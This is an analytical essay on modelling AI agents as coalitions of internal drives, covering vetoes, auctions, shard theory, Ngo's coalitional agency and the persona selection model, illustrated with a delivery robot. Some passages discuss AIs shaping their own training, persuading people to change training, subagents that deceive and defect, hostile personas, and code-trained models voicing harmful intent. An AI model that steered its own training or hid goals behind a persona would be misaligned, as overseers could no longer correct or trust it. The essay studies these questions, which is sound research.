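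Some networks choose afresh each time and have no current option. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment of agents designed to leave some options unranked, suggests another version of the test for these networks. If one of the options an agent is willing to pick gets better, and the agent is still willing to pick all the same options, its preferences have a gap, because an indifferent agent would pick only the improved option. However, many networks choose with some randomness, so one with complete preferences might keep picking the same options after a small improvement, in slightly different proportions. Researchers would have to check whether the proportions change.

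Finally, **the agent should pass up gains that require a temporary loss to one drive**. Suppose the robot can get the improved full-speed route, worth 11 and 1, only if it first spends a day at walking pace while staff adjust the doors. The speed drive blocks the change because its value would fall from 10 to 6 for that day, even though both drives would gain in the end. Bewley describes a comparable loss. A person borrows 2 against next year's income, which will be 3 or 5, and an insurer unexpectedly offers cover against the lower income. The person declines because the offer isn't an improvement under every probability they consider possible. If they had allowed for the offer from the start, by borrowing slightly more and planning to buy a little cover, they would have gained under all of those probabilities.

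This last prediction is the weakest evidence for vetoes. A shortsighted agent with a single utility function would also refuse the day at walking pace if it cared enough about speed. And drives that judged whole plans would accept that day, because the plan leaves neither drive worse off overall.

Bewley proposes an experiment that researchers could adapt to networks. Subjects bet on the age of a stranger in a photograph, then receive offers of other bets, each to replace the one they hold. If the theory is right, a single set of probabilities should explain the whole sequence, with each accepted bet at least as good as the one it replaced under every probability in the set. For a network with vetoes, a single set of utility functions should explain the choices in the same way. Bewley worried that people would come to expect further offers and plan for them. Researchers can avoid this with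 a network by resetting it before each offer and telling it only what it currently holds.

Vetoes also block more changes as the number of drives grows. If each of ten drives independently had an even chance of favouring a proposed change, all ten would accept only about one change in a thousand. A network with many such drives would hardly ever change course, which is a reason to doubt that trained networks work this way throughout. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth pointed out that traders in a market care only about their own holdings, so most of them have no reason to block a given trade. He thought that parts of a human mind might likewise hold vetoes only over decisions that directly affect what they care about, as when people refuse to trade one sacred value against another.

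### Gaps without drives

The main objection to the committee model is that an agent can leave options unranked for reasons other than conflicting drives. Bewley's decision makers have only one utility function, and they leave options unranked because of ignorance. An agent might also stop comparing two plans because the comparison takes too much computation. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) give two reasons for economists to allow incomplete preferences: people may be unable to rank some options, or they may have complete preferences that researchers can only partly identify.

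The theorem of Dubra and colleagues can't settle which of these is true of an agent. It guarantees a set of utility functions for any preferences that satisfy its conditions, whatever produced them. A set that fits the robot's behaviour is therefore no proof that the robot contains a part for each function. Further experiments can narrow down the cause, because different gaps should close under different conditions:

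| Cause of the gap | What should close it |
|---|---|
| Conflict between vetoing drives | Suppressing one of the drives |
| Missing information | Telling the agent what it doesn't know |
| Limited computation | More time or computing power |
| Too few observations by researchers | Watching more choices |

The results would need careful interpretation, because new information could close a gap that a real conflict had caused. For example, if the robot learns that the corridor is empty, its caution drive may no longer block full speed.

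Defenders of the model can reply that it is descriptive and can be useful for prediction even if the agent has no members. Hill (2018) notes that economists have used incomplete preferences both to describe groups and to model individuals who stick to the status quo.

The reply is sound, but it limits what we can conclude from the model. Real committee members might trade their vetoes, as a later section discusses, but an agent that only behaves like a committee has no members who could trade.

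Researchers could also see the difference if they could intervene inside the robot. If the robot stays at walking pace because a caution drive is blocking the switch to full speed, suppressing that drive should send it down the corridor at full speed. If it does so because it can't tell how crowded the corridor is, there may be no single part whose removal would have that effect.

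## Competition and bidding for control

When two drives disagree under a veto rule, the system stays where it is. In some other systems, the stronger drive acts and the weaker one has no influence. AI researchers described systems of this kind as early as 1959. In later designs, the parts had to buy the right to act, using money they could earn only by being useful.

### The loudest part wins

Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, described a program for recognising patterns such as letters of the alphabet. He called its parts demons, and they work in four steps:

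1. Image demons store the incoming image.
2. Computational demons each measure one feature of it, such as the number of straight lines.
3. Cognitive demons, one for each letter, add up the features using their own weights. The better the match, the larger the output or, in Selfridge's metaphor, the louder the shout.
4. A decision demon picks the letter whose demon has the largest output.

If the R-demon's output is 0.8 and the P-demon's is 0.7, the program reports an R. It would do the same if the P-demon's output were 0, so even a close runner-up has no influence on the result. Selfridge noted that this choice is optimal under certain conditions, because it selects the candidate most similar to the pattern received. He also thought that a machine made of nearly independent modules would be easier to modify than one whose parts all interact.

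Many of today's networks similarly choose the output with the largest logit, but that alone doesn't make them contests between drives. Choosing the strongest contender rules out compromise only if the contenders are the drives themselves. In the delivery robot, if the speed drive and the caution drive compete, the stronger one sends the robot down the corridor at full speed or on the detour. If the three routes compete instead, each with an output equal to the average of its speed and caution scores, the outputs are 5, 6 and 5. The highest belongs to walking pace, which is the compromise.

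Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, extended the idea to a whole mind, which he described as a society of small parts that cannot think. In the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, an agent is a part simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency is an assembly of parts considered only in terms of what it accomplishes as a unit. A child's tower-building agency builds towers, but the agents in it only find blocks, grasp them and put them down. This distinction resembles the one between a committee description and a single-agent description.

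*3.1 Conflict* describes a child's mind in which Builder makes towers taller and Wrecker knocks them down. Both work under the agent Play-with-Blocks, which has won control from Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict, Play-with-Blocks becomes less able to suppress these rivals. If the conflict continues, it also weakens Play, the agent above Play-with-Blocks, and the child may stop playing and eat or sleep instead. Minsky called this the principle of non-compromise. As Nygren quotes it in *Glossary of Terms*, other agents take control and the conflicting agents are "dismissed".

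The outcome depends on which agents share a superior. In another of Minsky's examples, which Daily Papert's *Papert's Principle* reproduces in part, a child has to judge whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it from a wide jar into a narrow one. An agent called Tall favours "more" because the water stands higher, and an agent called Thin favours "less" because the column of water is narrower. Because they disagree, their shared superior gives no answer. An agent called Confined then answers that the amount is the same, since nobody added or removed any water. If Tall and Confined shared a superior, their conflict would block Confined's correct answer.

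Minsky's principle and the veto rule predict different behavior when speed and caution are deadlocked in front of the busy corridor. A robot with vetoes keeps its current route, while a robot built on Minsky's principle eventually does something else, such as recharging its battery. The principle doesn't specify how fast a conflict weakens the agents above it, so we can't use it to predict when a third drive will take over.

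### Rules that pay their suppliers

A part's strength should reflect how useful the part is, but this is hard to judge when success takes many steps. The robot earns its reward when it hands over a parcel, but it could do so only because it had called the lift a minute earlier. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, proposed to solve this problem with payments between parts. His parts are rules, each of which posts a message when its condition holds. A rule's strength works like a bank balance.

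When several rules' conditions hold, each of those rules bids a fraction of its strength, and rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders post their messages and transfer the strength they bid to the rules whose earlier messages met their conditions. If the environment then provides a payoff, the active rules share it equally.

Suppose the rule for handing over the parcel has a strength of 40 and bids a quarter of it. It gives 10 to the rule that called the lift and receives a reward of 20 from the environment, so its strength rises to 50. Next time, it bids 12.5. Its strength keeps rising toward 80, where it would give away 20 and receive 20. By then, the lift rule also receives about 20 each time, although the environment never rewards it directly.

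This income moves back only one rule per repetition, so it takes about ten repetitions to reach a rule ten steps before the payoff. Holland's remedy is a general rule, such as one for going home, that stays active throughout a plan. Because this rule is active at the payoff, on the next repetition it can pay the rule that started the plan.

A rule might also collect payments without doing anything useful, for example by posting the lift rule's message without calling the lift. But the parcel rule often can't act then, because the robot is on the wrong floor. Each time this happens, the rule that posted the message has paid its own bid and receives nothing, so it loses strength until it can no longer compete.

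Holland expected the bidding to produce general rules with exceptions. A rule such as "drive at full speed" may often be wrong and still earn more than it bids. A more specific rule, such as "slow down if someone is within two metres", outbids it in some of the cases where the general rule would be wrong, which also saves the general rule from losing its bid on a mistake. Different rules would then control the robot in different contexts. But Wilson, in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, found in experiments that bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged general rules with exceptions to form. He used a simplified system and cautioned that the standard one might behave differently.

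### Baum's economies

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Durdanovic wrote that systems like Holland's had never chained rules together to solve interesting problems. They blamed unclear ownership, because when several active rules share a payoff, a rule can profit from being active at the right moment even if its action does harm.

In their own system, Hayek, a single program owns the whole world at any moment and only the owner can act on it. Hayek runs a series of auctions:

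1. Each program simulates its actions and estimates the value of the state they would lead to.
2. It bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions and collects any reward.
4. It then sells the world to the next winner for that winner's bid.

A program that keeps overbidding loses money, and Hayek deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, give the copies capital and take a share of their profits. Every program also pays a small tax on the computing it uses.

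Baum and Durdanovic list the bids from one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free a marked car. The profits below are calculated from those bids and leave out taxes and profit shares.

| Auction | Winner | Bid paid | Received afterwards | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program A | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| 2 | Program B | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
| 3 | Program C | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
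| 4 | Program D | 13.74 | 13.85 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Program D | 13.85 | 13.00 (reward) | −0.85 |

The bids rise as the puzzle gets closer to a solution. Program D won the last two auctions, so in the final one it bought the world from itself. It slightly overestimated the reward and lost money on this puzzle, but it made a profit on others. Payments between programs cancel out, so the total profit of 6.25 is the reward minus the opening bid.

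The main test was a blocks world with four stacks of coloured blocks. Hayek had to copy the first stack, the target, onto the second by moving blocks among the other three stacks, and then declare that it had finished. It was rewarded only if the copy was correct. In its best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of problems with three colours and 200 blocks in the target stack. Competing methods could handle target stacks of at most 8 blocks.

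The economy in these runs had at least a thousand programs. Some removed wrong blocks, most added right ones, and a few signaled that the task was finished. Nobody had assigned these roles. Bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the program that made the most progress usually won.

Hayek's programming language included a function that counted the correct blocks, which helped it solve the problems. Without that function, Hayek could still solve problems with about 50 blocks. The neural network that reached 8 blocks had the same function and an easier version of the task. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) reported that an earlier version of Hayek solved blocks problems of any size, but that version also had simple built-in features and received rewards for partial progress.

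In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum says that prices in such an economy estimate the future reward from using a program, select the program that acts next, and admit a newcomer only if it is expected to be more useful than its direct competitors. Baum and Durdanovic argue that this requires property rights and conserved money. Everything must have an owner, every trade must be voluntary, and whatever one program pays, another must receive. Under these rules, if the existing programs accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the world pays the whole system.

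They tested this by breaking the rules. In some runs, Hayek chose the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the world by outbidding everyone else. These runs never got past six blocks, even with the counting function. When money could appear from nowhere, sometimes because of a bug, the programs that found ways to collect it flourished and cooperation on the task disappeared. When taxes drained money too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random programs. At least in this system, self-interested parts served the common task only while the designers enforced the right rules.

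### An auction that rewards honest bids

Because Hayek's winners pay their own bids, a program that could predict its rivals' bids would do best to bid just above the runner-up, regardless of its own estimate of the world's value. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, add that, to their knowledge, nobody had proved that such bidding schemes maximise the whole system's reward. They instead use a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

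Their simplest experiment has four actions, which earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a bidder for each. If everyone bids their true value, the bidder for the best action wins, pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2. No bidder can gain by bidding anything else:

- The winner pays 0.6 for any bid above 0.6. If it bids less than that, it loses the auction and its profit of 0.2.
- The runner-up would have to bid more than 0.8 to win. It would then pay 0.8 for a reward of 0.6 and lose 0.2.

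The same reasoning works for any values. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so its best bid is its true value, whatever the others bid.

When a task takes several steps, the winner also sells the resulting state to the next winner. Its profit is

*profit* = *r* + *γb*′ − *p*

where *r* is the immediate reward, *b*′ is the winning bid in the next auction, *p* is the second-highest bid in the current one, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. For example, if handing over the parcel earns 10 and *γ* is 0.9, calling the lift is worth 9 even though it earns no reward itself. If the next-best action is worth 7, the lift bidder pays 7 and makes a profit of 2.

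A truthful bid in this setting is the total discounted reward the system can expect if the bidder acts now and the best bidders act afterwards. When all bidders bid truthfully, the highest bid always belongs to the best action. Chang and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no bidder can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. Local trades can therefore solve the global task without any part planning for the whole.

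However, this auction can create money, because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest. If the buyer bids 50 and the runner-up bids 7, the auction creates 43 units, and bidders in earlier auctions start to compete for them. Chang and colleagues saw such bubbles in a task with six positions in a row and a reward at the right-hand end. When payments didn't balance, the bidder for moving left could outbid the bidder for moving right. To prevent this, they make at least two copies of every bidder. In the truthful equilibrium, the two highest bids are then equal, so the buyer pays what the seller receives.

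Bidding can also settle into a bad equilibrium. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, but their bidders bid 100 and 0. The worse action wins and its bidder pays nothing, while the better action's bidder would have to pay 100 to get 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. Copies don't rule this out in theory, because every rival would still face a price of 100, but in the experiments, systems with copies were less likely to get stuck in poor solutions.

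### What would serve as money in a network

In all these economies, the designer supplies the auction, the money and the reward. The same is true of the recent *Economy of Minds*, which adapts Baum's machine to agents that share one language model and differ only in their prompts. Each agent has a condition for taking part, a way of acting, a bid and some wealth. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, the researchers have tested groups of 10 to 17 agents, and one group's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 15.9% to 57%. The market operates between copies of the model, whose weights stay fixed, so the result is not evidence of a market inside a single network.

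In a network trained by gradient descent, the reward or the training loss would take the place of the external reward. An equivalent of the auction is harder to find. Parts of a network can inhibit one another, and some large networks have a router that activates a few sub-networks at a time, but the winners don't have to pay for control in either case.

The best candidate for a price is the gradient. The essay *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* argues that prices are gradients on a network's activations, the signals that pass between its parts, and that markets and backpropagation are equivalent. Backpropagation computes these gradients by working backwards from the output. Suppose each extra unit of braking raises the expected reward by 3, and each extra unit of signal from a part that detects people raises braking by 2. Backpropagation multiplies these numbers, so a unit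 of the detector's signal is worth 6. As in Holland's lift rule, the detector gets credit through the part that uses its output.

In ordinary gradient descent, the gradient determines how training changes each weight, but it doesn't give any part of the network a budget to save, spend on control elsewhere or use up. A part also can't block a change. If weakening the caution part would increase the reward, training tends to weaken it. Chang and colleagues make the related point that one optimisation problem couples all the weights in a network trained by backpropagation, so the weights have no objectives of their own. A network can still have a built-in economy. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade of 1989, which they also cite, payments take the form of changes to the weights.

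A part of a network that training has strengthened may also gain influence in other situations, but its large weights differ from wealth because using them doesn't reduce them. Researchers could test whether drives have a budget by letting one drive win several conflicts in a row and then presenting the same conflict again. If winning uses up a budget, that drive should eventually lose. A budget can run down only if the network carries some record from one decision to the next. A network with fixed weights and no memory responds to the same input in the same way, or with the same probabilities, so its drives can't be using up a budget.

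### Whose goal it is

The bidders in Hayek and in Chang and colleagues' systems all earn money from the same reward and compete over how to earn it, whereas the robot's speed and caution drives have different goals. If the reward is the average of the speed and caution scores and each route has a bidder, the bidder for walking pace wins with a bid of 6 and pays 5. In that case, the auction selects the route with the highest weighted sum of the two scores.

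If the two drives bid for control instead, each gains 10 by getting its favourite route rather than the other's. A speed drive with 12 units of money can bid the full 10, but a caution drive with 8 can't match it. The robot never travels at walking pace under this arrangement, and which drive controls it depends on how each earns its money. If only fast deliveries brought in money, the speed drive would accumulate it and the caution drive would run out, which would end in capture. Agents whose drives learn from separate rewards, examined in a later section, match this case more closely.

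In the economies with a single reward, the goal changes with the reward as long as learning continues. Chang and colleagues trained one economy to open a red door and reach a green target, then moved the reward to a blue target. The economy already had bidders for reaching each target, and it adapted much faster than a conventional network that chose among the same three skills. Reaching the green target was therefore a goal of the economy only while it was rewarded.

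The answer changes if learning stops and the bids stay fixed. The same economy would then keep heading for the green target after the reward moved, so "reach green" would predict its behaviour better than "maximise reward". This agrees with Turner's argument that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming the network's goal. Language models usually run with fixed weights, so what they pursue in use depends on what training left in the network, even if the reward used in training no longer exists.

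An economy may also have no stable goal, because its choices can depend on how wealth is distributed, as they can in Wentworth's financial market. In Hayek, a poor program with an accurate estimate can lose to a richer program with a worse one. Researchers could test for this by moving money between programs while leaving their estimates and the reward unchanged. If the system then acts differently, its goal can't be inferred from the reward alone, and predicting its choices requires knowing each program's balance.

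## Coalitions that bargain

In an auction, the losing drives have no influence on what the system does. Drives that bargain can settle on an option that none of them ranks first, as the speed and caution drives do when both prefer walking pace to a coin toss. To bargain, drives would have to anticipate what happens without a deal and keep the deals they make. It is doubtful whether parts of a trained network can do either.

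### Shards

Shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope published in 2022, is an account of where such drives might come from, mainly in people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a shard as an influence on decisions, created by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. Suppose a friend's smile triggers a person's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. The next time the friend is nearby, this "friendship shard" pushes the person toward spending time with them.

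Turner and Pope describe the way shards combine as a kind of bidding. A shard formed around drinking juice makes the person more likely to choose plans they expect to end in juice, and may make other plans less likely. Unlike the programs in Hayek, shards don't pay for this influence, so the "bidding" could just be the sum of their effects on each plan. It would be bargaining only if each shard also took account of what the others would do.

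In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope says he thinks people's values affect both how they compare plans and which plans occur to them. Someone whose mother is in a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her, and probably never thinks of an explosion that would throw her body out. If networks work similarly, a drive could decide the outcome of a conflict before the network compares any plans. The robot's caution drive might keep it from ever considering full speed, and an experiment that measured only how the robot scores its options would miss this.

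*shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the way people learn values less local. For example, someone who hears that a brand of juice is contaminated may avoid it everywhere, without ever having had a bad experience with it. Such a drive would be less tied to its original context than a shard. Evidence about people is only indirect evidence about networks, and a later section describes a search for shards in a network that solves mazes.

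### Ngo's three premises

Richard Ngo makes bargaining central in *Coalitional agency*. He begins with the problem of how an agent can keep its goals when its beliefs change. In his example, a medieval believer wants above all to go to heaven, then becomes convinced that neither heaven nor souls exist. If the goal were completely fixed, the believer would have to keep acting on increasingly contrived hypotheticals in which God exists. It makes more sense to drop the goal or adapt it, for example by trying to avoid torture while alive. Ngo therefore expects agents to balance preserving their goals against making them simpler and more unified, which he calls systematising. He models this balance with three premises and answers an objection to each.

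**Goals are subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation.** Attributing such understanding to a whole AI is already controversial, and Ngo concedes that attributing it to parts of one is more speculative. But he argues that people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without attributing it to parts of a person, and that similar dynamics often appear at different scales. He considers the premise plausible for a part that corresponds to a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller parts. The robot's caution drive would be a poor candidate, since it might be little more than a person detector connected to the brakes.

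The agent also has the goal of systematising its goals, and this goal bargains with the others over how they develop. One objection is that gradient descent changes a network without the consent of its parts. Ngo answers that in the long term, AIs could influence their own training by selecting or creating the data, by choosing what to explore or think about with the resulting updates in mind, or by persuading people to change the training. This reply doesn't cover simpler networks, which can't do any of these things deliberately.

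**Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements, but they don't dominate the agent's behaviour.** Nothing inside an agent enforces agreements the way a court would. A later version of the agent may find that an earlier version made a burdensome promise by mistake, and the earlier version may have been too limited to predict whether the promise would hold. Ngo suggests that, by symmetry, an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping commitments. He presents this as a question for research.

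Ngo suggests that a subagent aligned with human interests could gain influence because it could easily warn people about the other subagents, even if it never did. This follows from the premises, but a fixed weighted sum would not predict it. To test it, researchers could give the robot's caution drive access to an alarm that summons a supervisor. If the drives bargain, the robot should slow down even though the alarm stays silent. A single agent that expected the alarm to go off would also slow down, so the experiment would need a second robot for comparison, whose alarm responds to the same events but isn't connected to the caution drive.

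Ngo also warns that an agent may become dysfunctional, as some large organisations do, when many subagents have a say in every decision. As one remedy, he considers giving each subagent a clearly bounded area of responsibility, much as Wentworth suggested for vetoes. He describes the whole framework as speculative and vague.

### Markets, auctions and votes inside one agent

In 2025, Ngo proposed mechanisms that such a coalition might use. He starts by criticizing weighted sums. Suppose the robot has spare hours each week, which one drive wants to spend mapping shortcuts and another wants to spend testing the brakes, and each drive values its hours in proportion to how many it gets. Maximizing a weighted sum of these values gives every hour to the drive with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, so the slightest bonus for one drive could shift all the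 hours to it. The drives might want a fair split, but no choice of weights makes a fair split score higher than every other division.

One reader objected that drives with such preferences would not need a fair split. If each were equally likely to be the one that uses hours more efficiently, both would willingly agree in advance to give all the hours to the more efficient drive. Another reader argued that any deal worth making puts the drives on the Pareto frontier, where no drive can gain unless another loses, and that agents that reach the frontier maximise a weighted sum, perhaps with weights chosen by a coin toss. Ngo replied to the first reader that such a deal encourages each party to misstate its costs and gives the loser a strong incentive to break it.

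The disagreement therefore depends on whether drives can deceive and defect. If they can't, Ngo's complaint is much weaker for networks. If they can, he expects them to bargain over incentive-compatible procedures, which each party does best by following honestly. An example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. Agreeing on a procedure also means the parties don't have to foresee every decision they will face.

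Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of decision-making:

| Task | Procedure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting events | Prediction market | Subagents profit from correcting wrong or inconsistent forecasts |
| Choosing actions | Auction | A winner that pays its bid and collects the reward has no reason to bid more than it expects to earn |
| Weighing values | Vote | No later event shows which values were right, so a market could not settle its bets |

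He favours holding the vote by random ballot, in which each voter's favourite option wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. This encourages compromise. With equal shares, for example, the ballot is the same as the earlier coin toss, worth 5 to each drive, so both would do better by switching their votes to walking pace.

Bargaining also rewards extreme opening positions, as Ngo acknowledges. Suppose a fourth option, returning to the depot, is worth 9 to the caution drive and −4 to the speed drive. If the caution drive credibly threatens to vote for it, the speed drive's expected value without a deal falls from 5 to 3, while the caution drive's falls only from 5 to 4.5. The speed drive would then accept a slow route that it would otherwise have refused, worth 4 to it and 8 to the caution drive.

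Ngo conjectures that idealised bargaining would often lead to some combination of procedures like a market and a vote. The market prices would then be the agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goal, though that goal could shift with the drives' bargaining positions. Nobody has shown that training produces anything like this, and the earlier difficulty of finding money inside a network applies to these markets too.

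### Drives as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo's model gives a mathematical condition for a coalition that benefits all its members. Each drive is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and the drive favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. To combine two drives, Lee and colleagues multiply their distributions:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^*w*₂ ÷ *Z*

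where *P*(*o*) is the probability that the whole gives to outcome *o*, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are positive weights that add up to 1, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This rule suits networks that add logits, then turn them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Since *e*²⁺¹ = *e*² × *e*¹, adding the drives' logits is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. The rule is also a weighted sum in which each drive's utility is the logarithm of its probability, followed by a random choice that favours high totals. If two drives' logits add up, that is therefore evidence for the weighted-sum view and doesn't show that the drives bargain.

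A drive's welfare is the expected logarithm of the probability it assigns to the outcome that occurs. The drive gains from the combination if its welfare is higher when the outcome comes from the whole's distribution than when it comes from the drive's own.

Suppose the robot can drive along the left, the right or the middle of an empty corridor. One drive gives these options probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, and the other gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. With equal weights, the combined value for each option is the square root of the product of its two probabilities. The combined values are 0.03 for the left, 0.03 for the right and 0.90 for the middle, which total 0.96. Dividing each value by 0.96 gives the third row of the table.

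| Source of the outcome | Left | Right | Middle | Left-leaning drive's welfare | Right-leaning drive's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning drive | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.900 | −0.358 | −0.533 |
| Right-leaning drive | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 | −0.533 | −0.358 |
| Product | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.938 | −0.318 | −0.318 |
| Average | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 | −0.445 | −0.445 |

The product raises both drives' welfare from −0.358 to −0.318 by making the middle, which both already favoured, more likely. The probability of each drive's preferred side falls from 0.09 to 0.031.

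Lee and colleagues prove that two drives cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes. If one drive gives the left a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, their equally weighted product gives it about 0.79. The second drive gains because the outcome it favours becomes more likely, but the first loses. If the drives favour opposite sides, both lose. With three or more outcomes, all the drives in a set can sometimes gain, as in the corridor.

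Averaging the distributions never makes every member better off, because an average is typically more spread out than its members, and this measure of welfare is higher for more concentrated distributions. A random ballot produces exactly such an average when nobody makes a deal, so Ngo's voters could all gain only if they changed their votes.

### What counts as a gain

Some sets of drives can't all gain under any positive weights, for example when each drive concentrates on a different outcome. The speed and caution drives are close to this case. If their original scores for full speed, walking pace and the detour serve as logits, each drive's expected score is 9.93 when it alone controls the robot, 5.58 under the equally weighted product, and 5.02 when a coin toss decides which drive takes control. Lee and colleagues compare the product with sole control, whereas drives that bargain would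 compare it with what they expect without a deal.

A drive can also gain without a partner. If the left-leaning drive squares its probabilities and rescales them, it chooses the middle 99% of the time and its welfare rises to −0.129, far above what the coalition offers. Always choosing the middle would give it its highest possible welfare, −0.105, and no combination could improve on that. The coalition is therefore an improvement only over a drive that acts more randomly than is best for its own welfare.

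The choice of log probability as welfare is also questionable. Lee and colleagues justify it by noting that language models are trained to maximise the log probability of text. But that training uses the log probability that the whole network assigns to real text. A drive's welfare is the log probability that one part of the network assigns to the network's own output, which the training objective does not directly reward.

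The same output can also come from many different sets of drives. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros splits into any number of distinct components. For example, the corridor robot's output is also the equally weighted product of (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and roughly (0.001, 0.001, 0.998). Both drives lose by combining. An observer who saw only the output couldn't tell whether it came from a coalition that benefits its members.

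Even if we knew what each part adds to the logits, the weights would still be a matter of convention. In the corridor example, each drive has a weight of one half, but weights of two thirds and one third can give the same logits if the first drive's distribution is flatter and the second's sharper. The second drive's welfare then falls from −0.146 to −0.351 when it joins, although nothing in the network has changed.

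### Benevolent and antagonistic personas

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the Waluigi effect, named after the antagonistic counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make hostile replies easier to elicit. In their model, the helpful and hostile personas are both components of the product. One theorem assumes that a benevolent persona gains weight while the output barely changes. Something must then offset that persona's added influence, and the theorem gives a lower bound on how much of the offset comes from antagonistic personas gaining weight. The bound is lower if other benevolent personas lose weight, since that also offsets the added influence.

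The paper highlights a special case with one antagonistic persona, in which none of the others loses weight. It concludes that the antagonistic persona must gain weight if the output changes little enough. But the weights always add up to 1, so if the benevolent persona gains weight and none of the others loses any, the antagonistic one must lose weight. The conditions of this special case therefore can't all hold. The conclusion could still hold if a neutral persona lost weight instead, but only when the output barely changes, and developers usually train a model to change what it does.

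A second theorem compares two ways to make bad outcomes less likely when the output may change only by a small, fixed amount. In the model, bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it works better than strengthening the benevolent persona alone. Lee and colleagues caution that the personas are names for components of the model and need not match any circuit in a real network. They describe their results as primarily theoretical, and their outline of the appendices lists derivations and proofs but no experiments on trained networks. A direct test would train copies of one language model by each method, allow the same amount of change in both, and compare how often they misbehave.

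## One context-sensitive agent

A simpler account than bargaining is that the agent has one set of values, which call for different behaviour in different situations. A person who is curt at work and playful at home is still one person. Likewise, the delivery robot may have a single utility function that takes the number of people nearby as an input.

This account avoids the question of how many drives there are, which behaviour alone can't settle. It also explains coordination between settings. For example, the person at home remembers a meeting arranged at work and sets an alarm for it, which would be surprising if separate parts took turns in control and shared nothing. The drives in a committee could share a memory and a planner, but the more they share, the less the committee account differs from this one.

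### A character selected from many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a detailed single-agent account of language models. It compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. The model learns these characters in pre-training, when it learns to predict text, because predicting what someone in a story will say requires representing what that person believes and wants. Post-training on conversations between a user and an "Assistant" then refines one of these characters. On this account, one should predict what the finished system will do by asking what the Assistant is like.

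Some of the evidence comes from training with unexpectedly wide effects. A model that learns to write insecure code may also start saying it wants to harm people. If separate drives governed coding and attitudes to people, it would be unclear why training one changes the other. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user's message explicitly requests insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear.

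*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect with fiction. After training on stories about pairs of characters with opposite habits, models took on the habits of the character who more resembled an AI assistant. Some roles may not influence a model in this way. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) uses "persona" only for stable regions in the space of a network's internal states, and accepts that many characters a model can play are too short-lived to count as personas.

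*ANIMASK* (2026) found that assigned roles have limited influence on a model's decisions. It had six language models play characters in simulated stories, then compared their decisions with those the same models made without the character description. The decisions differed only about a quarter of the time. One character, Isolde Varne, is described as putting her own supremacy above any moral restraint, but when that description called for force, the model playing her chose caution, as it did without the description. This doesn't refute Marks and colleagues, because the default behavior that prevailed over Isolde's description could itself be the Assistant's.

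The result of a coin-toss experiment is harder to explain. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who would ask for help with a dice problem if a coin came up heads, and for a script to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The model was writing the user's words, but the result matched the Assistant's preferences. Either the Assistant's traits also affect text the model writes for others, or the network has preferences of its own.

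Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of the network's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the character. At the other, an alien agent plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In between, a simple router might choose which character speaks. If developers trained a model to hold users' attention, the router might learn to search for a character that did so, giving the system a goal that none of its characters had.

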